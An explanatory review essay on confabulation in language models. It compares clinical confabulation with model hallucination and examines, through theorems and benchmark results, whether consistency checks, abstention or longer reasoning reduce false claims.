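# Confabulation in language models: is a missing consistency check the cause, and does longer reasoning help?

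## What confabulation is and what a missing check would mean

In research on language models, confabulation means producing false claims fluently and without intent to deceive, when the model lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to use it. A chatbot that gives a precise but wrong birth year for a little-known chemist is confabulating. Most of the technical literature calls this "hallucination", a word that often covers other errors too. One popular explanation is that models confabulate because nothing checks their claims against what else they have output or stored. If so, a model should confabulate less when it has more time to reason or is told to criticise its own draft.

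A language model is a large neural network that developers train to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one, the program appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) explains that chatbots can choose at random among the top candidates to vary the prose, so the pick need not be the most likely token. If the text so far is "She was born in", the network might give 1953 a probability of 8% and 1950 a probability of 7%. The finished sentence sounds equally certain with either year.

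Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in the company's late-2025 podcast episode *The Future of Intelligence* that a language model has a probability for the next token, but that this does not give its confidence in a whole fact or statement.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out a long reasoning trace before it answers. In 2024, OpenAI presented its early reasoning model o1 as able to explore different approaches before reaching a solution. The model writes the trace token by token, but it can use what it has already written as input, so a later line can redo a sum or reject an earlier guess. Researchers call the computation spent while answering test-time compute. On a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, one of the o1 researchers explained why more of it helps using the example of Sudoku, where a solver can try many grids and easily recognise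 the correct one. A correct birth year is harder to recognise because wrong years look just like it.

### Two failures in the clinic

The word "confabulation" comes from neurology. According to *What is confabulation?* (Hirstein, 2009), the neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke used "Konfabulationen" in the early 1900s for the false memory reports of patients with an amnesia now named after Korsakoff. For example, a man who retired twenty years ago might say, when asked about yesterday, that he was at the office doing the year-end inventory. Later writers also applied the term to patients who deny that they are paralysed or blind, many of whom have no obvious memory disorder.

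Hirstein, a philosopher, argues that all these conditions require two failures. First, a memory or perceptual system breaks down and produces a baseless thought. Then the brain's executive processes, whose work includes checking such thoughts, fail to reject it. His definition of confabulation has six criteria: the person makes a claim, believes it, is confident of it, bases it on an ill-grounded thought, does not know the thought is ill-grounded, and should know. The best evidence for a separate checking failure comes from comparing patients. Those with damage only to the rear parts of the memory system, such as the hippocampus, have intact frontal lobes. They freely admit that they cannot remember, and they are not prone to confabulate.

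The philosopher Levy, in a 2005 review of Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction*, thought the theory had one stage too many. Many confabulations are plausible to anyone who does not know that the patient has spent six months in hospital, so the process that generates them may be working normally. Perhaps healthy brains produce wild hypotheses all the time and a check rejects them. Or perhaps both the generating process and the check work in some patients, who explain themselves in the ordinary way but lack access to the information they need. Similar alternatives later appeared in much of the argument about language models.

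The psychologist Morris Moscovitch, who calls confabulation "honest lying", describes such a check in *Confabulation* (1995). In his account, remembering is partly a search, and monitoring processes test whether a recovered memory meets the goal of the search and is consistent with the person's other knowledge and memories. If it fails, the search starts again.

Moscovitch's patient HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal damage, told an interviewer that he had been married for about four months. According to his records, he had been married for over 30 years. He also said he had four children, the eldest aged 32, and laughed: "Not bad for 4 months!" When asked to explain this, he said that he and his wife had adopted the children. He then described an earlier marriage and a divorce under further questioning, and after the interviewer brought up his Catholicism, he said the first marriage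 had been invalid. Moscovitch calls these later inventions secondary confabulations, false claims that explain away a conflict created by the first one. HW noticed the contradiction, so his problem was in how he responded to it.

The Swiss neurologist Armin Schnider disputes the idea that confabulators have lost a deliberate, high-level check. Schnider (2003) separates provoked confabulations, which questions or memory tests elicit and which healthy people also produce when pressed for details, from spontaneous ones, which patients believe and sometimes act on. General executive failures did not distinguish his spontaneous confabulators from other patients with equally severe amnesia, but a picture task did. Participants saw a series of pictures and had to spot repeats, then saw the same pictures in a new order and had to spot only repeats within that second run. False alarms rose more from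 the first run to the second in every spontaneous confabulator than in any non-confabulating amnesic or healthy subject.

According to Schnider's *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2013), the normal filter acts 200 to 300 milliseconds after a memory becomes active, before the person has recognised its content. On this account, the missing check is fast and preconscious, and it tests whether a thought belongs to the present rather than whether it fits the person's other beliefs. Nothing in the account suggests that more deliberation would restore it.

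### Whether the word fits machines

Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because a hallucination, in medicine, is a perception with no outside stimulus, and a text model perceives nothing when it gets a date wrong. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued from a clinical standpoint that a more precise metaphor would give researchers and the public a better shared understanding of these systems. The journalist Benj Edwards argued in Ars Technica the same year that a chatbot fills blanks with plausible words, much as a person who confabulates fills a gap in memory convincingly and without meaning to deceive.

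Pantsar and Fabry reject both terms, along with "bullshitting". They argue that a metaphor fails if its source is unclear, if the two things it compares are not similar enough, or if nobody can map one onto the other. Even clinicians don't agree on what "confabulation" means. Narrowing it to false memories of one's own past removes the ambiguity but creates a worse problem, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. They add that people confabulate partly to make sense of events that matter to them, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do this.

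The complaint that "confabulation" is ambiguous is mostly resolved if a writer defines the word and keeps to that definition. The complaint that model errors differ from clinical confabulation is a good reason not to assume that they share the clinical explanation. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, a 2026 comparison of model errors with human psychopathology, similarly argues that the two resemble each other in observable behaviour but have fundamentally different mechanisms.

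Language models also differ from confabulating patients in behaviour, because the patients do not fill every gap in their memory. Schnider reports that confabulators are no more likely than other amnesics to answer questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites similar results for questions that nearly everyone would answer with "I don't know", such as who was president of Mexico in 1975. In *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, the philosophy blogger Hilarius Bookbinder describes asking the chatbot Grok to explain the made-up phrase "13 monkeys in a blender". Grok offered an interpretation, a Reddit post in which the phrase supposedly appeared, and a possible band of that name, where a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome might well have admitted not knowing the phrase.

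### The missing-check hypothesis

Let *c* be a claim that a model is about to output, and let *K* be the other claims that the model makes or accepts. A relation check tests whether *c* and *K* could all be true together. The missing-check hypothesis is that models confabulate because they do not run this check on what they generate. The hypothesis explains much only if the false claims would fail the check, since the check would not stop false claims that pass it. People who favour the hypothesis rarely argue that the false claims would fail.

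Versions of this view have circulated since the first months of ChatGPT. The blog post *LLMs Confabulate, Just Like Us* (2023) compared a language model to a mind without the supervisory function that checks its guesses against reality, and suggested that the prompt "take it step by step" partly restores that function. A 2024 review for medical readers, *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, gives as one cause of hallucination that a model may not check whether its text is consistent "with its knowledge base or with reality". A model could pass one of these two tests and fail the other.

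Hassabis offers the most hopeful version of the missing-check explanation. He said in the Google DeepMind episode that talking to current models is a little like talking to someone on a bad day who says the first thing that comes to mind. He wants models to use their thinking steps to review what they have just output. He doubted that reasoning models yet consistently used their thinking time to double-check, and put progress at maybe halfway.

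Others think the missing check is inherent to how language models work. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) claims that language models formally match Korsakoff patients. On this account, both run only forwards, with no stage of reflection, and the process that makes an error also produces the fluency or conviction with which it is expressed, so detecting the error takes an outsider who knows the facts. That description fits a model that answers immediately, but it fits a reasoning model less well, because rereading earlier lines of a trace is a kind of reflection, however unreliable. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls models "constitutionally unable to fact check" and blames superficial understanding, which leads towards arguments about world models.

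People who think a consistency check is missing disagree about whether a model could perform the check itself. If Hassabis is right, more and better-directed reasoning should cut false claims substantially. But if the fault is built into the model, the same faulty process would produce the extra reasoning, so there is little reason to expect it to help.

### Four checks on one graduation date

"Checking" can mean at least four things. To tell them apart, suppose a model writes that a woman was born in 1953, was 22 when she graduated, and graduated in 1972.

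Checking the answer for internal consistency takes only simple arithmetic. Someone born in 1953 turned 19 in 1972, not 22, so at least one of the claims is false. It is impossible to tell which from the arithmetic alone, because the claims would be consistent if the birth year were 1950, the age were 19 or the graduation year were 1975.

If the model changes the graduation year to 1975, the biography becomes consistent, and no further check within the answer will detect a problem. But if she was really born in 1950 and graduated at 22 in 1972, the change has increased the number of false claims from one to two. HW did much the same when he said his children were adopted, which made his story consistent by adding another false claim.

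A check across repeated answers asks a model the same question several times. If the model gives the birth year as 1953, then 1948, then 1951, it is probably guessing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024, describes a detector based on this idea. In its example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. The method detects only disagreement between answers, so it is not meant to catch errors that a model repeats every time, such as those learned from its training text.

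A check against stored knowledge compares the claim with parametric knowledge, which is whatever the model's trained weights hold. If the weights also hold the fact that she started university in 1968, a birth year of 1953 should raise doubt, because it would make her 14 or 15 at the time. *BeliefBank* (2021) made this sort of comparison explicit by giving a language model a memory of its earlier answers and a mechanism for reasoning about conflicts between them. It then added relevant beliefs, such as "a swallow is not a fish", to the prompts for new questions. But if the model has stored nothing else about the woman, 1953 is compatible with all its stored knowledge. Birth years are often arbitrary facts, meaning that nobody can infer them from other facts.

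The remaining option is an outside check, which means looking at something other than the model, such as the university's register or her birth certificate. Only this check settles the matter in the 1975 version. The other comparisons are all relation checks. Clinicians face the same problem. Moscovitch notes that many confabulations are coherent and commonplace, and that clinicians can identify them only by asking friends or relatives or by comparing what the patient has said on other occasions.

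In philosophy, coherentism holds that a belief is justified if it fits into a mutually supporting system of beliefs. The standard objection, which Hilarius Bookbinder applies to chatbots, is that the beliefs in a delusion or a conspiracy theory can also fit together. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) likewise lists factual inaccuracy and self-contradiction as separate classes of failure, and it recommends consistency checks across turns to address self-contradiction.

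The checks also explain why two papers use "confabulation" in nearly opposite senses. In the *Nature* paper, it means a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use it for a confident error that persists across every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any variant produces the correct answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after people who say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark although they know it was Noah. The sotorasib error is a confabulation under the first definition and a semantic illusion under the second. Here "confabulation" covers both, since a speaker may lack the knowledge or fail to use it.

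### Two ways to count errors

A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. How a study treats abstentions can reverse its conclusion. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

Two rates need keeping apart. With *R* right answers, *W* wrong answers and *A* abstentions:

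- wrong-answer rate = *W* / (*R* + *W* + *A*), the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly;
- missed-question hallucination rate = *W* / (*W* + *A*), the share of the questions it did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

Here is an invented case, with one model answering the same ten questions twice.

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong-answer rate | Missed-question hallucination rate |
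|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30% | 60% |
| Long reasoning | 8 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

With longer reasoning, the model gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but it no longer abstains on any question. Hallucination therefore falls by a third if measured by the number of wrong answers, but rises to 100% if measured as the share of questions not answered correctly that get a wrong answer instead of an abstention. Someone who wants ten answers will prefer the second row, while someone who needs to know which answers to distrust may prefer the first, where the model flagged two of the questions it could not answer.

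### What the rival explanations predict

The missing-check hypothesis predicts that longer reasoning lowers the wrong-answer rate when the model has enough information to detect the error. The improvement should be largest for claims that contradict each other, like the 1972 graduation, and should depend on how much of the extra text the model uses to check its claims rather than repeat earlier reasoning.

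One rival explanation is that the fact is not in the model's weights, or not in a form the model can retrieve. If so, longer reasoning should help with answers the model can work out from what it knows, but barely change its accuracy on arbitrary facts. However long it reasoned about a stranger's birthday, it would still have about one chance in 365 of naming it, whereas a document or a search would help. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that missing knowledge explains some of the errors. They re-evaluated 14 existing methods on two models and found that error-correction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on errors that no rewording fixed. Their count of the latter is an upper limit, though, because one more paraphrase might have produced the right answer.

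The other rival explanation, rewarded guessing, accounts for why a model answers even when it lacks the knowledge, which missing knowledge alone does not explain. On a multiple-choice test with four options and no penalty for mistakes, a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average and a blank earns nothing. The writer Scott Alexander, in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, says that models state falsehoods for the same reason he used to fill in bubble C at school. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring uncertainty, likewise attributes these falsehoods to training that rewards fluent answers over well-judged abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves, by linking generating text to judging its validity, that standard training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained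 none. Its analysis also covers reasoning models.

These explanations can all be true of the same wrong answer. The model may have lacked the fact, been trained to answer anyway, and had no check to catch the error. Hassabis, who has called for models to go back over their answers more, also told the Google DeepMind podcast that many current hallucinations occur because the model answers when it probably should not. The disagreement is over which cause accounts for most of the errors, and therefore which remedy is worth pursuing.

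If rewarded guessing accounts for most confabulations, longer reasoning may well raise the number of right answers, but it doesn't change the incentive to guess. The model should still answer questions it cannot solve, so the missed-question hallucination rate should stay high. The rate could even rise if the model finds a weak reason to prefer 1953 during a long trace, where a shorter one would have ended in "I don't know". Changing the scoring to reward abstention should lower the rate without any extra reasoning.

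## What can be proved about checking and false claims

Two groups have proved theorems that bear on these predictions. One relates how often a model produces false output to how well its own probabilities separate true texts from false ones. The other limits what extra computation can achieve without changing the model's weights. Neither group set out to study relation checks, but both theorems limit what these checks can do.

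### Turning a generator into a classifier

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Its main theorem concerns pretraining, the stage at which a network learns to predict text, before developers train it further to act as an assistant. Pretraining produces what researchers call a base model.

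Each text in a finite set of plausible texts belongs to either the valid texts *V* or the errors *E*. For statements of one person's birthday in a fixed format, ignoring leap years, *V* has one member and *E* has 364. The training text comes from a probability distribution *p* that never produces an error. This assumption is generous, because real training text contains many mistakes, which should only increase a model's errors. The trained model is a second distribution, *p̂*, which is meant to approximate *p*. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* gives to texts in *E*.

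Is-It-Valid is a hypothetical test in which a classifier must tell valid texts from errors. Half of the items are valid texts drawn from *p*, and the other half are errors drawn at random from *E*, each equally likely. Any language model can serve as the classifier, since it gives every text a probability. It accepts a text as valid if *p̂* gives the text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. For the birthday, the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The share of items misclassified by this rule is err_iiv. Nobody has to run the test on a real model, because the rule only uses probabilities that the model already has.

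Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the rule can fail. One is to accept a false text. The test presents any particular false text with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model generates each one the rule accepts with probability above 1/|*E*|. Each accepted false text is therefore at least twice as likely to appear in the model's output as in the test.

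The rule may also reject true texts. If those texts make up 15% of the training distribution, they add 7.5 percentage points to err_iiv, because only half the test items come from that distribution. A model that imitates its training text well will also produce texts below the threshold about 15% of the time. Very little of that output can be true, since each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*| and there are only |*V*| valid texts, so together they make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of all the model's output. The rest of the 15% is errors.

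So |*V*|/|*E*| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The remaining term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does. If those shares are 70% and 69%, δ is 0.01. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, meaning a match between probabilities and actual frequencies. Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the two shares differed, the model could lower its training loss just by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together.

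Take err_iiv = 0.10, |*V*|/|*E*| = 1/364 and δ = 0.01. Then

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01 ≈ 0.19.

A base model whose probabilities sort 90% of the test items correctly produces errors at least 19% of the time. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid response, the ratio of valid responses to errors becomes 2/364 and this minimum falls to about 18%.

The bound can come very close to the true error rate. A model with no information about a birthday might give each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold. The rule rejects every date, including the right one, which makes up half the test items, so err_iiv is 0.5. Nothing lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 363/364, and the actual rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

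### Facts that appear once in training

A model's probabilities poorly separate valid texts from invalid ones when there is no pattern to learn. OpenAI's web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this to an algorithm labelling pet photographs with each pet's birthday. More photographs of other pets will not help it label a new pet. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns.

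*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. A calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The later work extends this result to cover prompts and abstentions.

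The errors fall on facts that the model has never seen. A model can memorise a fact it has seen once, but the number of such facts helps estimate how many it has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a tiny training set mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two strangers once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so the chance that the next mention concerns someone not yet mentioned is about 20%.

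The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the key step in the proof. The birthdays of people absent from the training text had no influence on training, so one can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training finished. No rule fixed by then can do better on them, on average, than a coin toss.

The full bound subtracts 2/364, δ and a term for sampling error, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With a million examples the sampling term is 0.12, which is more than half of the 20%. With a billion it is 0.005, and a perfectly calibrated model must get at least about 19% wrong.

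A matching result shows that a calibrated model need not make many more errors than this. One algorithm memorises every answer it sees. For other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. Its error rate in the same case is about 20%, and all of its errors come from guessing at facts that were not in its training text.

Some well-known confabulations do not fit this account. Models have often invented references, even though articles and books usually appear many times in training text, on CVs, in indexes and in other people's reference lists. Kalai and Vempala conclude that such errors are not statistically necessary. They suggest that models may have too little capacity to store all the titles, and that looking titles up in a database would help even if the database contained only information from the training text.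 An invented reference, unlike an invented birthday for a stranger, can therefore be a failure to use available information.

### Why abstention escapes the bound and test scores discourage it

The theorem rules out low error only for models that continue to imitate their training text. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is not a counterexample because its δ is large. Suppose the training text answers 90% of questions and abstains on 10%. All of the model's output lies above the threshold, but only 10% of the training text does, so δ is 0.9 and the bound drops below zero.

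*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a less extreme example, a program that has a question-and-answer database and a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Adding abstentions to the training text is not enough to produce this behaviour. A calibrated model abstains as often as the writers of that text did, and they abstained when they didn't know a fact themselves, regardless of whether the model has it stored.

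Later training could teach a model to abstain when it should. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they reward guessing, like a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still rate that response below a fair answer that contains false claims.

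They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but its missed-question hallucination rate was 97%, against 25% for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers added an instruction to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points, but its share of wrong answers rose by 56 points.

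If a wrong answer loses *L* marks, a model that is right with probability *q* scores *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* marks on average by answering. This is positive only if *q* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of one mark and 90% for a penalty of nine. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state such a penalty in each question, so that the same model can guess in one setting and decline to answer in another.

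One experiment by Kalai and colleagues bears directly on the missing-check hypothesis because it adds a relation check. Four leading models from late 2025 or earlier each answered every SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the procedure abstained if they did not. The wrong-answer rates in this table are calculated from the accuracies and net scores that Kalai and colleagues report.

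| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude, so at least some confabulations fail a relation check. The improvement came from abstaining rather than from supplying missing facts, and every model also lost some right answers. A developer who chooses between systems by accuracy would reject the check in all four cases. Models may lack such a check partly because it would lower their scores.

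Stating the scoring rule in the prompt did not eliminate overconfidence. When abstaining earned 75% credit, each of the four models, without the added check, would have scored higher by never answering. Training under such a rule might have more effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Whether the theorem shows that a check is missing

The theorem supports the missing-check hypothesis less than one might expect from the similarity between "the model cannot distinguish valid from invalid" and "the model does not check its claims".

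The Is-It-Valid rule compares the probability of one whole text with a fixed number, so it performs no relation check. A biography with three claims counts as a single text, and it belongs to *E* if any of the claims is false, whether or not they contradict each other. A model could therefore fail the test badly without ever contradicting itself.

The test also makes self-checking look more effective than it is, because the test's errors are random, while a model checking its own draft has to catch the errors it tends to make. The rule might reject 363 of the 364 wrong birthdays and accept the one that the model usually gives. It would then score very well on the false half of the test but be useless for catching that model's mistakes.

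The missing-check hypothesis would be right in some cases. Suppose a model gives the true date a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% evenly among the 364 wrong dates. The rule then classifies every date correctly, yet half of the model's sampled answers are false. Choosing the most probable date would remove every error, because the model has the information but its output procedure does not make full use of it. A well-calibrated base model cannot have these probabilities, since its δ would be 0.5, but an assistant can, because its later training often disturbs calibration.

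Some real errors can also be remedied this way. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong, such as which of two numbers is larger. The same goes for a summary that contradicts its source document, because a filter can compare the two and discard the bad summary.

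By contrast, the proof for arbitrary facts absent from the training text applies to any algorithm that learns from that text, whatever checking method it uses. Adding a missing relation check would therefore not make the answer right.

### Extra computation on the same weights

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) proves a limit on what a reasoning model can gain by spending thousands of tokens on a question. The proof covers any procedure that sends a series of queries to a fixed model, lets each query depend on the earlier responses, and then computes a final answer from the transcript. The procedure may also read the model's probabilities. This includes long reasoning traces, voting among many samples, self-critique, and every relation check that uses only the question and the model's own claims.

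Let *A* be the true answer to a question *c*, let *T* be the transcript and let *R* be the final answer. The true answer can influence the transcript only through the model's weights, because it left whatever trace it has there during training. Each query depends on the transcript so far, and each response depends on the query and the weights. This gives a chain, *A* → *p̂* → *T* → *R*, to which the data-processing inequality applies:

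I(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *p̂* | *c*).

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that processing can lose information about the true answer but cannot add any. A birthday with 365 equally likely dates starts with about 8.5 bits of uncertainty. If the weights hold no information about the date, a reasoning trace will hold none either, even after ten thousand tokens.

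Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this into a limit on accuracy. With *m* equally likely answers,

Pr(*R* ≠ *A*) ≥ 1 − (I(*A*; *p̂* | *c*) + log 2)/log *m*.

For 365 dates and zero information, the right-hand side is 1 − log 2/log 365, or 0.88, so the procedure must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is much too low, since a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time. The gap comes mainly from a shortcut in the proof, which replaces the uncertainty about whether the answer is right with its largest possible value, log 2. The uncertainty is that large only when right and wrong answers are equally likely, but here almost every answer is wrong. Without the shortcut, and counting only the 364 wrong dates instead of all 365, the inequality gives a minimum failure rate of exactly 364/365.

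This formula counts an abstention as a failure, so the bound alone does not determine the rate of false claims. Zhao and colleagues separate abstentions from wrong answers. The wrong-answer rate is the share of questions answered minus the share answered correctly, and extra computation cannot raise the share answered correctly above its ceiling. If longer reasoning makes a model attempt more questions whose answers it lacks, false claims must rise. Whether models do this is an empirical question, which the same researchers tested on 14 reasoning models.

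A check can still be useful despite the limit on information. A model with no information about a person's birthday may still have good information about whether it ever learned that birthday. Extra computation could use this to replace a guess with "I don't know", which would remove the confabulation but hardly change accuracy. OpenAI's web summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a related example, in which a small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

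### Information-limited and compute-limited questions

The inequality does not rule out reasoning helping when the weights already hold the relevant information. Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited if the model has enough information but has not fully extracted or used it, and information-limited if the model has too little information, which computation alone cannot fix.

Whether a question about someone's birthday is information-limited depends on what the model has stored. Suppose it has stored that a man was born on the day of the first Moon landing and, separately, that the landing took place on 20 July 1969. It may fail to give his birthday when answering immediately but succeed after writing out both facts. If it has stored neither fact nor any other clue, the question is information-limited. Arithmetic is at the opposite extreme because the question itself determines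 the answer, and the model needs to have stored only the method.

Many questions mix the two. A science problem may require a model to recall a principle and then apply it, and extra reasoning can help with applying the principle even if it can't help with recalling it. Some compute-limited questions are also infeasible to answer in practice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the example of decrypting a message without the key. A large set of coded and plain messages may determine the key in principle, but if the cipher is secure, no feasible amount of reasoning will find it, and a calibrated model will output wrong decryptions.

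An outside source changes the limit on what a model can achieve, because the transcript can then contain information that was never in the weights. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. With a search tool, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, while wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

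The formal result assumes that candidate answers are equally likely and that facts are independent. Guessing works better when some answers are more likely than others. If 90% of the people in a town share a surname, guessing that surname is usually right, even with no information about the individual. Relaxing the independence assumption matters more for relation checks, which need facts that constrain one another.

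### How much consistency buys

Suppose a model makes three claims, each with 100 possible values, and one equation fixes the third value once the first two are known. For example, birth year and age at graduation determine graduation year. There are 100 × 100 × 100, or 1,000,000, possible sets of claims. The first two claims can take any values, so 100 × 100, or 10,000, sets satisfy the equation, but only one of these is true.

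A relation check therefore rejects 99% of all possible sets, but a model that guesses at random until its claims agree still has only one chance in 10,000 of getting all three right. The check also makes no individual claim more likely to be true. For example, 100 of the 10,000 consistent sets contain the true birth year, which is 1%, the same share as among the original million.

If the birth year is known independently, 100 of the 10,000 consistent sets remain. If the age is known too, only one remains, and the equation gives the graduation year. A second independent equation would also cut the 10,000 sets to 100, and a third would leave one, but someone would have to know that these equations are true.

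A consistency check can help even when no single claim is certain. Suppose each of the three claims comes from a separate source that is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the 99 wrong values at random. Before any check, the chance that all three are right is 73%. One wrong claim always breaks the equation, and two or three wrong claims satisfy it only if their errors cancel, which happens in about 1% of such cases. If the claims pass the check, the chance that all three are right is above 99.9%.

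That calculation depends on the sources being separate. A language model writes its claims one after another, and each can depend on the earlier ones. If it guesses a birth year and an age at graduation, then adds them to get the graduation year, the three claims will agree even if both guesses are wrong.

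## Experiments on contradictions between a model's own claims

When researchers asked GPT-4 in 2023 whether 9677 is prime, it said no and gave the factorisation 13 × 745. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. Asked in a separate conversation whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 answered no. That answer contradicts the factorisation, so a relation check could have caught the error. Experiments are needed to find out how many confabulations conflict with a model's other claims in this way.

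### A wrong answer and the claims that defend it

The example comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024). They use "snowballing" for cases where an early mistake leads a model to make further false claims it would not otherwise make.

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, using pairs for which no such senator existed. Each question in the last set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked about a route that the flights did not allow. A model that gets such a question wrong has to support its answer with a claim that is easy to check, such as a factor, a senator's name or a flight. The researchers extracted that claim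 and asked the same model about it in a new session.

| Model and date | Questions answered wrongly | Own false claims rejected when asked separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT), spring 2023 | 60% | 67% |
| GPT-4, spring 2023 | 83% | 87% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2024 | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-4, March 2024 | 76% | 93% |

These results come from models that have long been superseded, and the error rates don't estimate how often the models erred in ordinary use. Within each set, every question has the same right answer, so a model with a habit of answering "no" would fail the whole primality set. GPT-4 nearly did in March 2024, when it denied that 494 of the 500 primes were prime. The same habit could also make the model look as if it recognised its mistakes, because the right answer to "Is 9677 divisible by 13?" is also "no". But it can't explain the results on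 the other two sets, where the original mistake was a "yes". On those sets, the 2023 version of GPT-4 rejected its own claim after 94% of its flight errors and 74% of its senator errors.

So the missing-check hypothesis is based on a real phenomenon. However, GPT-4's answer about 9677 was consistent on its main point, since 9677 would not be prime if 13 were a factor. The answer conflicted with arithmetic that GPT-4 got right elsewhere. A consistency check could have ruled out 13 as a factor, but that would not have shown whether 9677 has some other factor.

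### Why committing early produces the error

Zhang and colleagues blame the errors on the models answering before they reasoned. GPT-4 began its reply with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 98% of the time, so the network had to settle the question while computing a single token. Theoretical work suggests that transformers, the type of network these models use, can't do that for large enough instances of problems like primality or route-finding, because the steps must be done in sequence. (The result depends on standard but unproved conjectures about computational complexity.) The first word is then partly a guess. The network reads that word when it computes every later token, and a coherent continuation of "No, 9677 is not prime" includes a factor.

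The training text may make this worse, because published writing rarely includes the mistakes and corrections from earlier drafts. A model therefore sees few examples of a writer stating something false and then taking it back.

If early commitment is the cause, reasoning before answering should help, and it did. With "Let's think step by step" added to the question, GPT-3.5's average error rate fell from 60% to 9%. Making the sampling more random made little difference. The instruction was less reliable on harder versions that combined three questions in one, such as asking which of three numbers were not prime, where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 went back to stating conclusions before working them out. They got more than half of these wrong, and over 65% of the wrong answers again contained claims that the model rejected when asked about them separately.

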